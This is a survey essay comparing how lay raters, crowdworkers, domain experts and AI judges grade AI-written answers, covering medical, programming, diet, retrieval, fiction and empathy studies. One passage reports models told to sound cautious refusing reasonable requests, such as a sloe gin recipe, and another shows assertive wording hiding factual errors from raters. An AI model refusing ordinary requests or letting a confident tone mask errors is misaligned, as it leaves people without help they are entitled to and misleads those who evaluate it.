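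The participants may still have noticed some difference, since they also rated the high-accuracy answers above the low-accuracy ones on five-point scales for trustworthiness (4.26 against 4.06) and completeness (4.03 against 3.77). Shekar and colleagues' main analysis compares each kind of AI answer with the doctors' answers but not with the other kind, so it doesn't show whether these gaps are larger than chance would produce. Even if the gaps are real, they wouldn't help a developer much. A filter based on the participants' verdicts would accept 87 of every 100 low-accuracy answers and reject five of every 100 high-accuracy ones.

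Participants could easily accept a doubtful answer. One patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The doctor said no, explaining that the usual cause is a collapsed lung and the treatment is a drainage tube between the ribs. GPT-3 said the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. A participant assigned GPT-3's answer wouldn't have seen the doctor's, and such a cautious answer would have sounded plausible coming from a doctor.

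The doctors' answers may have received low marks partly because both kinds of AI answer were written more clearly, whatever their content. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in readability scores, but participants said they understood the AI answers better, at 4.58 and 4.48 out of 5, than the doctors' answers, at 3.97. The published examples of doctors' answers contain typing errors and abrupt openings, and one doctor began by correcting the patient's ideas about pacemakers. Length doesn't explain the low marks, since all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

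The physicians' labels have weaknesses too. Three of the four physicians later rated the doctors' answers as well. They knew which answers came from AI, and they rated those significantly lower for accuracy. Six other physicians, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference. So some answers may be in the low-accuracy group partly because the physicians distrusted AI. An answer could also be labelled "low" for three "maybes" and a "yes", which indicates doubt more than error. For both reasons, 87% probably overstates how often lay readers accept answers that are actually wrong.

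GPT-3 is also several generations old. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) used much newer models but far fewer raters. The study collected one answer each from ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 posts from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions. Five physicians, most of them residents, and ten lay people, averaging about 25 years old, rated all 90 answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written which.

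| Mean rating, 1 to 5 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: medical accuracy | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Physicians: completeness | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Physicians: potential harm (lower is better) | 1.69 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| Lay raters: trustworthiness | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Lay raters: actionability | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |
| Lay raters: ease of understanding | 3.83 | 4.03 | 4.20 |

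Afolabi and colleagues conclude that the physicians separated the models while the lay raters scored them all about equally well, which is true of trustworthiness but not of actionability, meaning whether an answer gave clear steps to take. On actionability, the lay raters ranked the models in the same order as the physicians, and their scores were 0.71 points apart, compared with 0.54 points for the physicians' accuracy scores. On ease of understanding, the lay raters ranked the models in the opposite order. A developer relying on this lay panel would therefore have chosen the physicians' favourite model if they asked only about actionability, but the physicians' lowest-rated model if they asked only about ease of understanding.

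The lay raters scored trustworthiness, which their instructions explained as whether an answer would "sound reliable and believable". They were not asked about accuracy. Their nearly flat trust scores therefore show that their trust was a poor guide to accuracy, but not how well they would have judged accuracy if asked.

The lay raters were worse at judging individual answers than at comparing whole models. For each model, Afolabi and colleagues correlated the lay ratings with the physicians' ratings across the 30 answers. Averaged over the three lay questions and the three models, their published correlations were 0.29 with logical consistency and 0.03 with medical accuracy. Lay ratings of actionability put the models in the same order as the physicians did, but their correlations with accuracy were only 0.11 for Claude, −0.19 for ChatGPT and 0.00 for Gemini. The lay raters could apparently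 tell which model tended to give more useful advice and, to some extent, whether an answer was logically consistent, but they had much more trouble telling which of a model's answers were medically accurate.

These results come from 30 posts and two noisy panels. The intraclass correlation was 0.49 for the physicians' average scores and 0.50 for the lay raters', so even panels with the same underlying view of the answers would have produced correlations of only about 0.5. The observed correlation of 0.29 is respectable against that limit. The one encouraging result for accuracy was a correlation of 0.47 between the lay raters' trust in Gemini's answers and the physicians' accuracy scores. But the equivalent figures were 0.03 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for Claude, and a few of the 45 published correlations would be large by chance alone.

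### Choosing the better answer and finding its errors

Developers who ask raters which answer is better may hope that the raters will also notice errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) asked about preference and errors separately. They compared ChatGPT 3.5's answers with those of the drug information centre at Hannover Medical School on 70 queries that health professionals and a couple of medical students had sent to the centre. The three evaluators were physicians with one, four and 23 years of experience, and all three co-wrote the paper. The results therefore concern degrees of medical expertise and can't show how a lay rater would do.

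The evaluators preferred the centre's reply in 69, 68 and 70 of the 70 cases. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.94 for these preferences but only 0.49 for whether each reply contained factual errors. These figures imply that any two evaluators agreed about 97% of the time on which reply was better and about 80% on whether a reply contained an error.

The specialist with 23 years of experience found errors in 39 of ChatGPT's replies, the physician with one year in 32, and the physician with four years in 23. The physician with four years must therefore have passed at least 16 replies that the specialist thought were wrong. More experience didn't always mean more errors found, since the physician with one year found errors in more of these replies than the one with four. The specialist found errors in 12 of the centre's own replies, while the two junior physicians found them in four and five. The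 evaluators sometimes counted an omission as an error, so part of their disagreement was probably about what counts as an error.

They could still agree on the better reply because a physician who catches one serious mistake can choose correctly while missing several others. For example, ChatGPT described tazobactam, a drug given with an antibiotic, as a sedative, and Actrapid, a brand of insulin, as a painkiller. The evaluators also recognised all but one of the ChatGPT replies as a chatbot's, so distrust of chatbots may have influenced their choices. They weren't swayed by length, since ChatGPT's replies were longer, with a median of 186 words against the centre's 77.

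When two answers are closer in quality, there may be no such blunder, and choosing the better one depends more on finding subtle errors. The near-perfect agreement in Hannover is therefore a poor guide to comparisons between two good models.

An older study suggests that people can miss errors even in programming answers, which should be easier to check than drug advice because a programmer can run the code. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2024), Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and found incorrect information in 52% of them. Twelve participants with programming experience then compared answers from ChatGPT and the forum. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, partly because they were thorough and well written, and overlooked wrong information in them 39% of the time.

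The participants mostly caught errors that were obvious on reading and tended to miss those that required running the code or opening the documentation. Current models program far better, so the 52% error rate is out of date. The participants' reluctance to check is probably still common among people who use chatbots to write code, many of whom know less about the subject than the participants did.

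### What each group looks for

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) used 25 prompts about diet and 25 about mental health, each with one answer from GPT-4o and one from the older GPT-3.5. Ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists chose the better answers in their own fields, and ten lay crowdworkers in each field did the same. GPT-4 also chose between the answers as an automated judge.

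The crowdworkers agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time in both fields. The dietitians agreed with it 64% of the time and with one another 75% of the time. The psychologists agreed with it 60% of the time and with one another 72% of the time. GPT-4 was therefore a better substitute for lay raters than for experts.

Szymanski and colleagues report no direct comparison between the lay raters and the experts, and the other figures don't establish that the two groups disagreed a good deal. If the crowdworkers sided with GPT-4 80% of the time and the dietitians did so 64% of the time, the two groups could have agreed with each other anywhere from 44% to 84% of the time. The top of that range is higher than the dietitians' agreement among themselves. The sample of prompts is also small, and the 16-point gap in dietetics is equivalent to only four prompts out of 25.

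The experts also explained their choices in writing. One dietitian wrote that an answer should have warned a person with diabetes about the dangers of a ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful because it told someone what condition they probably had from a couple of vague symptoms. GPT-4's explanations often missed problems like these and praised answers for being detailed. The experts valued detail too, but some preferred a shorter answer that wouldn't overwhelm a client. The crowdworkers gave only an overall choice, so it's unclear whether a preference for detail explains why they sided with GPT-4.

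Some of the same researchers later asked experts and lay people what a good answer should contain. Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, interviewed five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten lay people who had received help from a dietitian or a tutor. Each participant read three prompts and wrote criteria for grading answers to them. They then read three models' answers to each prompt and revised their criteria.

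The experts wrote more specific criteria than the lay participants. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20% of the recommended daily limit for added sugar and at least 10% of the daily value for fibre. A lay participant wanted it to list every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. The dietitians wrote an average of 1.2 criteria about diet safety before they saw any answers and 2.0 afterwards, while the lay participants wrote none at either stage. After reading an answer about weight loss that recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a rule against both. The lay participants read the same answers but added no such rule. In mathematics, the teachers wrote criteria about correct concepts and terminology, but the lay participants wrote none.

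The two groups differed less clearly on presentation. Before seeing any answers to the nutrition prompts, lay participants wrote an average of 1.8 criteria about visual formatting and the dietitians wrote none. After seeing answers, the dietitians wrote 1.4 about formatting and 4.2 about whether the answer was understandable, compared with 1.6 and 1.8 from the lay participants. So an interest in presentation doesn't by itself distinguish lay raters from experts. The absence of safety criteria is more worrying, because someone who never considers whether a diet is safe is unlikely to mark down an answer that recommends an unsafe one.

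This was a small interview study, and writing criteria isn't the same as grading. A lay rater might notice a dangerous recommendation without having written a rule about it. But the interviews suggest that if developers let lay raters supply their own criteria, some important ones would be missing.

### Where crowdworkers do well

Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) had more success with crowdworkers in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, partly because they asked narrower questions. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system finds documents relevant to a query and then writes an answer from them, usually with citations. The researchers collected six answers on each of 65 topics, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, and hired 420 crowdworkers to compare the answers in pairs.

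For each pair, the crowdworkers said which answer better addressed the query, was easier to follow, had a more consistent style, covered more aspects of the topic, explained things in more detail, was clearer about how different views fit together, and was better overall. Five people judged each of 1,352 pairs on all seven questions, which gave 47,320 judgements.

The researchers took precautions that cheaper studies often skip. They accepted only native English speakers who had completed at least 500 earlier tasks with an approval rate above 99%, and they rejected anyone who finished a 15-pair questionnaire in under ten minutes. They combined the five votes on each question about a pair, giving more weight to workers who seemed more competent, and each combined verdict cost 30 cents. Gienapp and colleagues concluded that these judgements were reliable and cost-effective compared with several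 alternatives, including judgements by GPT-4o and scores for single answers.

Gienapp and colleagues also compared a sample of the crowd's judgements with experts' judgements to check for errors that most of the crowdworkers shared, and found no evidence of systematic failure.

However, they deliberately left out factual correctness and consistency with the source documents. To judge either, the crowdworkers would have had to compare each answer with its sources in detail, and they spent an average of only 100 seconds on each pair. The criterion "better answers the query" comes closest to correctness, but a confidently worded wrong answer can seem to answer a query very well. The good result applies to qualities that a careful reader can judge from the text, much as in the word-sense and emotion tasks on which Snow and colleagues found crowdworkers very reliable in 2008.

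### Tasks on which the groups agree

Non-experts seem to come closest to experts when the answer itself contains everything they need to judge it. The best evidence is the r/AskDocs ratings. The same lay people rated the same answers, and their ratings were more clearly related to the physicians' scores for logical consistency than for medical accuracy. A reader can notice that an answer contradicts itself without knowing any medicine. The programmers who missed errors they could have found by running the code fit the same pattern, although they knew enough to check and mostly needed to make the effort.

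Answers are also easier to judge when they differ greatly in quality. The Hannover physicians nearly always agreed on the better reply when one of the two might contain an error as basic as calling insulin a painkiller, and crowdworkers seemed adequate judges of translation while systems still made obvious mistakes. Older studies are therefore hard to apply to current models, because raters who could catch GPT-3.5's worst errors may not catch the rarer and subtler errors of a model from 2026.

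More specific questions may also help, but there is less evidence for this. For example, anyone with a nutrition label can check whether a cereal has less than 20% of the daily limit for added sugar, even if they don't know why a dietitian chose that figure. None of these studies tested whether giving lay raters the experts' criteria improved their grading. Gienapp and colleagues asked specific questions, but they also screened their workers carefully and avoided questions of fact, so we can't tell how much the wording contributed.

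Agreement can also rise because more of the answers are right, without the raters getting any better at judging them. In Shekar and colleagues' experiment, lay readers accepted 95% of accurate answers and 87% of inaccurate ones. If those rates stay fixed and 56% of a model's answers are accurate, as GPT-3's were by the physicians' labels, lay readers will agree with the physicians 59% of the time. If 95% are accurate, they will agree 91% of the time.

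## Studies in which both groups judge writing and empathy

When experts and non-experts disagree about which of two pieces of fiction is better written, or whether a reply to someone in distress is kind enough, the non-experts may be missing something, or the two groups may like different things. No fact independent of the raters settles these disagreements, as it would if they disagreed about whether a drug interaction was dangerous.

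Some people think those trained in writing or communication should set the standard for judging writing and empathy because they notice merits and faults that others overlook, while others think readers should set it because stories and messages of support are meant for them. Developers take a side, often without saying so, whenever they decide which raters to hire.

### Early studies of stories and poems

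Researchers who built story-writing models around 2020 often had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers rate the stories. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, surveyed 45 papers on open-ended text and found that the vast majority left out crucial details about these rating tasks. They also had Turk workers and English teachers rate human and machine stories separately. The teachers clearly preferred the human stories, but the workers showed no such preference. The workers' judgements improved when they saw a machine's text next to a human's, which gave them something to calibrate against.

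*Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) repeated the teachers' half of the experiment with stories from GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and again found that teachers preferred the human stories. Their preference was unclear only for grammar. GPT-2 could usually write a grammatical sentence but had trouble writing a coherent plot, so it's hard to attribute the Turk workers' lack of preference to taste.

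*STORIUM* (2020) compared Mechanical Turk workers with users of an online storytelling platform, whom the paper describes as people invested in storytelling. The researchers collected three crowd ratings for each of 100 machine-written story entries per model, and concluded that crowd ratings were unreliable for stories with long and complicated contexts. According to Mechanical Turk's records, workers spent ten minutes on each task, but the researchers thought this figure was misleading. The platform's users were both the experts and the intended audience, so the Turk workers were a poor substitute whether the standard is expert judgement or the audience's judgement.

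Smithsonian Magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?* reports on a 2024 study in which Porter and Machery gave 1,634 people ten poems each, five by a famous poet and five written by ChatGPT-3.5 in that poet's style. The participants did slightly worse than chance at telling the two kinds apart. In a second experiment, people rated how much they liked the poems and gave ChatGPT's higher marks.

These readers were non-experts, so the study can't show what trained readers would have preferred. Davis (2024), a computer scientist, replied with a paper titled *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*. A poetry professor quoted in the University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* was more forgiving and thought the result might be a simple matter of taste.

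### Imitations of well-known authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a larger experiment in which both groups judged the same texts. Twenty-eight writers from leading American graduate creative writing programmes produced 150 excerpts of up to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang or Salman Rushdie. Their instructions included 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style and an outline of the excerpt's events.

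Language models wrote competing excerpts in two ways. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the prompted excerpts using only the writers' instructions. For the fine-tuned excerpts, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors.

The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers recruited through Prolific then compared the excerpts in pairs, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. Both groups judged which excerpt was better written and which better captured the real author's style. For the style question, they also saw a passage by that author. Three writers and about 20 general readers judged each pair on each question, which gave 10,920 judgements.

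Chakrabarty and colleagues report the results as *odds ratios*. The odds of something are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so an excerpt that readers choose 75% of the time has odds of 3. An odds ratio divides one set of odds by another. Here it divides the odds that a reader picks the AI excerpt by the odds that the reader picks the human one, so 1 means no preference and anything below 1 favours the human. Readers had to pick one of the two, so if p is the share of choices that went to the AI,

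OR = (p / (1 − p)) ÷ ((1 − p) / p) = (p / (1 − p))²

The study's odds ratios are the square of the odds of picking the AI excerpt over the human one, so they make a preference look larger than it is. For prompted text, trained readers had an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality, which the study describes as a roughly eight-fold preference for human writing. That means they picked the AI excerpt about 27% of the time, so they favoured the human one by a little under three to one. General readers had an odds ratio of 1.82, which means they picked the AI excerpt about 57% of the time.

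| | AI chosen, trained readers | AI chosen, general readers | Kappa, trained readers | Kappa, general readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% (OR 0.13) | 57% (OR 1.82) | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Prompted, author's style | 29% (OR 0.16) | 51% (OR 1.06) | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% (OR 1.87) | 70% (OR 5.42) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuned, author's style | 74% (OR 8.16) | 80% (OR 16.65) | 0.54 | 0.26 |

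The study reports the percentages for fine-tuned text, and those for prompted text are calculated from the odds ratios. The two groups leaned in opposite directions on the quality of prompted text, but fine-tuning led both to favour the AI's text. General readers still favoured fine-tuned text by a wider margin than experts did.

Comparing texts side by side had helped Karpinska and colleagues' Turk workers, but it didn't bring general readers into line with the trained ones. The general readers saw a human excerpt every time and still slightly preferred the prompted AI text. One likely reason is that models from 2024 made fewer blunders than those from 2021, so comparison with a human text no longer exposed an obvious failure.

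The kappas measure how much readers within each group agreed beyond chance. On the quality of prompted text, the trained readers' kappa of 0.41 implies that two of them agreed about 77% of the time, when chance would give 61%. The general readers' kappa of 0.08 implies agreement of about 55%, when chance would give 51%. One general reader's vote on a pair is therefore almost no help in predicting another's.

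Chakrabarty and colleagues expected this and attribute it to diverse tastes. Careless voting would also lower kappa, but the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison and made everyone explain their choices, so carelessness probably isn't the only cause. It also can't explain the lean towards AI, because random votes would pull the result towards 50%.

General readers' votes also become more consistent when they are combined. By the usual formula for averaging, the combined votes of 19 general readers on the quality of prompted text would have a reliability of about 0.62, close to the 0.68 for three trained readers. A developer could therefore get stable labels from either group, but the two groups would favour different texts.

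Trained readers agreed with one another most when their average preference was weakest. On the quality of fine-tuned text, they chose the AI only 58% of the time, yet their agreement (kappa) was 0.67. They must have agreed on which particular excerpts were better, some human and some AI. They can't have relied on the signs of machine writing that software detects, because the AI detector Pangram flagged only 3% of the fine-tuned excerpts.

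Pangram had flagged 97% of the prompted AI excerpts and none of the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that trained readers marked the prompted excerpts down for mannerisms such as clichés, which fine-tuning removed. That's plausible, but clichés accounted for only 16.4% of the link between Pangram's scores and the trained readers' choices, and three features of style together accounted for 25.4%. The link is also less informative than it sounds, because for these two sets of excerpts Pangram's score is little more than a label for whether an AI or a human wrote the text.

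### The reasons readers gave

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, examined the explanations that readers wrote for their choices. They used the same 28 trained readers but only 131 lay readers, and counted the majority verdict on each pair. By that count, trained readers preferred the human text for writing quality in 82.7% of the prompted pairs, and lay readers in 44.0%. The trained readers' figure is higher than the 73% for individual choices because a majority verdict leaves out the minority's choices.

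Lay readers often praised an excerpt because it flowed well, was better organised or was easier to follow. They called writing moving or beautiful but seldom said what made it so. Trained readers wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against 79, and quoted lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, what the characters' thoughts revealed and whether an image served the theme. Some of this difference reflects practice, since the trained readers were writers who also taught undergraduate writing classes and were used to explaining their criticisms.

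In one pair of excerpts, a character called Kant sends a defensive email to his friends and family. A trained reader preferred the excerpt full of internet slang because the slang caught Kant's humour and made him believable as someone who lives online. A lay reader had to reread the same excerpt, counted the slang against it, and preferred the other, which used simple language.

The two groups agreed on other pairs. A trained reader and a lay reader both preferred a fine-tuned model's imitation of Marilynne Robinson to a human's. The lay reader found it poetic and called a sentence about a wild berry beautiful. The trained reader pointed to the rhythm of parallel clauses about the dying wind and the sinking sun.

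Calling the lay readers' reasons superficial assumes a disputed view of what makes writing good. Ease of reading is a surface cue if the intended construct is literary merit, but for many readers it is part of what makes prose good. One lay reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, which is how Wallace often wrote. Readers saw no passage by Wallace for comparison. The complaint was a fair answer if they were asked which text was better written, but not if they were asked which one captured his style.

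Trained readers can also favour text because it is easy to read. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers and showed them AI excerpts they had preferred. One said that they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and may have passed over something more original. The writer said this after learning that a machine had written the text, so embarrassment may have influenced the explanation. Still, the comment suggests that both groups give weight to fluency, though to different degrees.

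### Judging empathy

In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) studied 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another offered support. Three communication experts, along with crowdworkers and language models, answered 21 questions about the supporters' replies, such as whether a reply validated the other person's emotions or gave practical advice. The questions came from four existing or new rating schemes, each applied to 50 conversations. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (Northwestern University, *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications*, 2026).

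The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences between ratings more than small ones. The experts' median agreement with one another was 0.58. The crowd's median agreement with the experts was 0.33, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was 0.60. But agreement depended heavily on the question.

| What the question asked about the reply | Experts with one another | Crowd with experts | Gemini with experts |
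|---|---|---|---|
| Did it offer practical advice? | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Did it encourage the person to say more? | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Would it make the person feel understood? | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Did it express warmth or concern? | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Did it dismiss the person's emotions? | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Did it communicate an understanding of the person's feelings? | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.59 |

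The experts agreed most about things that anyone can point to in the text, such as a question or a piece of advice. They agreed much less about whether a reply showed understanding, with two of the three pairs of experts having kappas below 0.30 and the third 0.62. Kumar and colleagues blame unclear definitions and the difficulty of guessing what a supporter intended. The experts also had trouble agreeing on whether replies were fluent, with kappas from 0.11 to 0.41, perhaps because most replies were about equally easy to read.

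The crowd reached this expert ceiling on four of the 21 questions, including warmth and relevance. This slightly overstates the crowd's performance, because its ratings were compared with the experts' median rating rather than a single expert's. The crowd did far worse on dismissiveness. In one conversation, a supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", which the experts considered dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions, a third thought it showed understanding, and a fourth thought it encouraged the person to say more.

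In 48% of the conversations that the experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. Crowdworkers also gave more generous ratings than the experts, on average, on 18 of the 21 questions. Kumar and colleagues suspect that crowdworkers gave supporters credit for meaning well. If so, the crowdworkers share a bias that hiring more of them wouldn't remove.

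All three experts co-authored the study, and one had trained with another, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared way of thinking about empathy. The comparison between Gemini and the crowdworkers was also uneven. Gemini's prompt included three examples with experts' scores and several pages of guidance, based on the researchers' reading of the literature, on topics such as validating feelings before offering solutions. The crowdworkers had little or no training, so the study doesn't show how they would have done with the same guidance. Even with this help, Gemini's agreement with the experts on dismissiveness was only 0.17. This matters because a developer checking a companion chatbot would particularly want to catch dismissive replies.

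One of the four sets of conversations also contained ratings from the people who had asked for support. On six questions, such as whether a reply made them feel understood, accepted or cared for, their ratings agreed more closely with the crowd's (median kappa 0.33) than with the experts' (0.11). Raters in both groups were asked to predict how the reply would make that person feel, so if the person's own report is the right answer, the crowd was closer to it than the experts were.

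Kumar and colleagues warn that the match between recipients' and crowdworkers' ratings may be artificial. People who have just received help may rate it highly out of politeness, and crowdworkers rate generously too, so the two groups' scores would be similarly high even if they disagreed about which replies were best. A rank correlation would help to show whether they agree, because it isn't affected by how generous each group is overall. But calling the higher ratings "inflation" assumes that the experts' lower ratings are correct. If people really felt better understood than the experts predicted, the experts were too harsh.

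### Experts or the audience

The question about authors' styles provides the best evidence that training helps people see what others miss. Readers had the real author's passage as a rough standard of correctness, so taste should have mattered less. Trained readers still judged the human imitations closer than the AI ones by more than two to one, while general readers split almost evenly. When fine-tuning made the AI text much closer to the author's style, general readers chose it 80% of the time and agreed with one another more, so they could apparently recognise a large difference in style but missed a smaller one.

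Agreement among trained readers is weaker evidence that they are authorities on quality in general. The writers had attended a small number of similar programmes, where they would have learned similar preferences, so some of their agreement may be shared bias. They preferred fine-tuned AI text to their colleagues' work, so they weren't simply favouring writers like themselves. But nothing besides their own judgement confirms that the excerpts they liked were better.

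Most books are sold to people without a degree in creative writing, which is a reason to take the general audience's judgement seriously. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe their general readers as broadly representative of people who buy books, and cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred AI passages. But people with a college degree and a Prolific account don't necessarily read authors like Han Kang. Those who do might side with the trained readers, as the users of a storytelling platform probably would. The general readers also hardly agreed with one another on individual pairs, even though 57% preferred the AI text, so a model trained to please the average reader will disappoint many others.

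A single sitting may also be a poor test of what an audience wants. Readers may enjoy a polished cliché at first but tire of it by the tenth story. If so, trained readers, who read a lot of fiction and criticise it for a living, might be predicting what other readers would come to think. No study here followed readers long enough to test this.

Whether a developer should ask experts or the audience depends on what the grade is for. Trained readers are better at judging whether a text captures an author's style, and communication experts are better at spotting a dismissive reply. If the aim is to make people feel understood, the recipient of the reply is the obvious person to ask. A crowdworker who reads the conversation afterwards is neither an expert nor the recipient, and a kappa of 0.33 is weak support for using the crowdworker's judgement in place of theirs.

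## Experiments that change an answer's style or accuracy and watch the ratings

When longer answers get higher grades, raters may be responding to the length, or the longer answers may be better. Grades of ordinary answers can't show which explanation is right, because good and bad answers tend to differ in several ways at once. An experimenter can separate the explanations by changing one thing at a time. For example, they can rewrite an answer in a more confident tone without changing its claims, then give the two versions to different raters at random. If the confident version scores reliably higher, the tone caused the difference. The experimenter can also keep the tone and insert a false statement to see whether the grade falls.

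In the rater model, changing an answer's tone measures b, the weight raters put on the surface cue, and adding an error measures a, the weight they put on quality. Both weights describe only the raters tested. An experiment on crowdworkers can show that a confident tone sways them, but it can't show that experts would resist it. Showing that requires both groups to grade the same altered answers.

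### Assertive answers and missed errors

Hosking and colleagues first examined 900 outputs whose style they hadn't altered, and found that factual errors lowered the crowd's quality scores much less than refusals to answer did. A second experiment helped to show whether the raters cared little about facts or hadn't noticed the errors.

For this experiment, five language models summarised news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. To most of the prompts, the researchers added a hidden instruction to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain as if the model didn't know the topic, to use technical language, or to use words suitable for a child. The experiment produced 1,500 texts, including those written without a style instruction.

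Three separate groups of crowdworkers graded the texts without seeing the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked seven kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and how complex each text was. Separating the groups was sensible because rating a text's assertiveness might influence the quality score a person gives it. The style ratings confirmed that the instructions had worked, but the simply worded texts were also rated as less assertive.

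Telling a model to sound authoritative could also make it get more facts wrong. To check, the researchers examined 300 texts for each kind of error and used their own judgements as the expert reference.

| Share of texts marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious instruction | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No style instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive instruction | 2.2% | 24.6% |

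The researchers found the most factual errors in the assertive texts, but the crowdworkers marked the fewest there. Even if every error the crowdworkers marked was real, these rates suggest they caught at most about 9% of the errors in the assertive texts, compared with 57% in the cautious ones. Complexity had no clear effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers marked.

The crowdworkers also missed more cases in assertive texts where a model had misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed what the news article reported. They marked this fault in 2.6% of the assertive texts, while the researchers marked it in 19.3%. Raters needed no specialist training to catch it, because the article was on the screen.

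Lack of effort therefore probably explains many of the misses. The instructions asked crowdworkers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but the typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two texts for seven kinds of error, given that each pair paid 60 pence and median pay was more than £13 an hour. The study also used the most common verdict on each text, so workers who hadn't looked anything up could outvote one who had.

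The researchers were not independent experts. They had written the hidden instructions, expected assertiveness to hide errors, and could probably guess which texts were meant to be assertive. Their percentages also imply small counts, such as 14 wrong texts out of 57 assertive ones and 6 out of 48 cautious ones. Chance could produce a difference of that size, so the assertive texts may not have been more prone to error. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the gap between 2.2% and 24.6%.

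Quality scores also rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which causes which, since a good answer may seem assertive because it is good.

The hidden instructions also changed the content. Models with the cautious instruction refused reasonable requests 24% of the time, compared with 3.5% for models with no style instruction. Asked how to make sloe gin, one cautious model claimed to know little about it, described making ordinary gin instead and suggested asking a friend. The same model gave a recipe under the assertive instruction. Raters have good reason to prefer the recipe whatever its tone, so the correlation of 0.68 is weak evidence that they reward tone for its own sake. The missed errors are better evidence that tone misleads them. The researchers didn't score overall quality themselves,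 so the study doesn't show whether experts would have liked the assertive texts as much as the crowd did.

The study's attention check showed that noticing one fault can make raters more likely to report others. Crowdworkers sometimes saw a text that a model had written for a different prompt. They correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they were also more likely to mark it as factually wrong and self-contradictory, even though neither fault depends on the prompt. Thorndike described this halo effect in ratings of teachers. The effect also makes it harder to explain why people who had just filled in the error checklist gave overall scores more closely related to the errors. The checklist may have made them take errors more seriously, but a single bad impression could also have lowered both sets of marks.

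### Planted errors

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, controlled the content more tightly by planting the errors. They chose 40 general questions that anyone could answer and had GPT-4 write six kinds of answer to each: correct, with one minor factual error, with several minor factual errors, with several major factual errors, with spelling mistakes, and with bad grammar. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. Wu and Aji read all the answers and edited any that lacked the intended flaw.

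Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared the answers in pairs, as did GPT-4 and Claude-1, an early Anthropic model. Twenty people with master's degrees from English-speaking countries also judged 200 of the 5,280 pairs. Wu and Aji call them experts, but the degrees could be in any subject, so "graduates" is more accurate. Comparing their judgements with the Turk workers' shows what a longer education or more careful reading might add, but not the effect of specialist knowledge.

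Wu and Aji converted the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess that works much like the Bradley-Terry scores on leaderboards. An answer rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The percentages below are calculated from these ratings.

| How often the correct 100-word answer should beat | Crowd | Graduates | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
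| One minor factual error | 52% | 54% | 60% | 58% |
| Several minor factual errors | 58% | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| Several major factual errors | 59% | 83% | 97% | 88% |
| Spelling mistakes | 57% | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Bad grammar | 61% | 58% | 98% | 92% |
| No errors, but half the length | 67% | 68% | 90% | 82% |

The crowd penalised short answers more than answers with several major errors. Based on the ratings, the crowd would choose a long answer with major errors over a short correct one 58% of the time, and the graduates would do so 31% of the time. GPT-4 almost always chose the correct answer over one with major errors, but it penalised bad grammar even more heavily than major errors.

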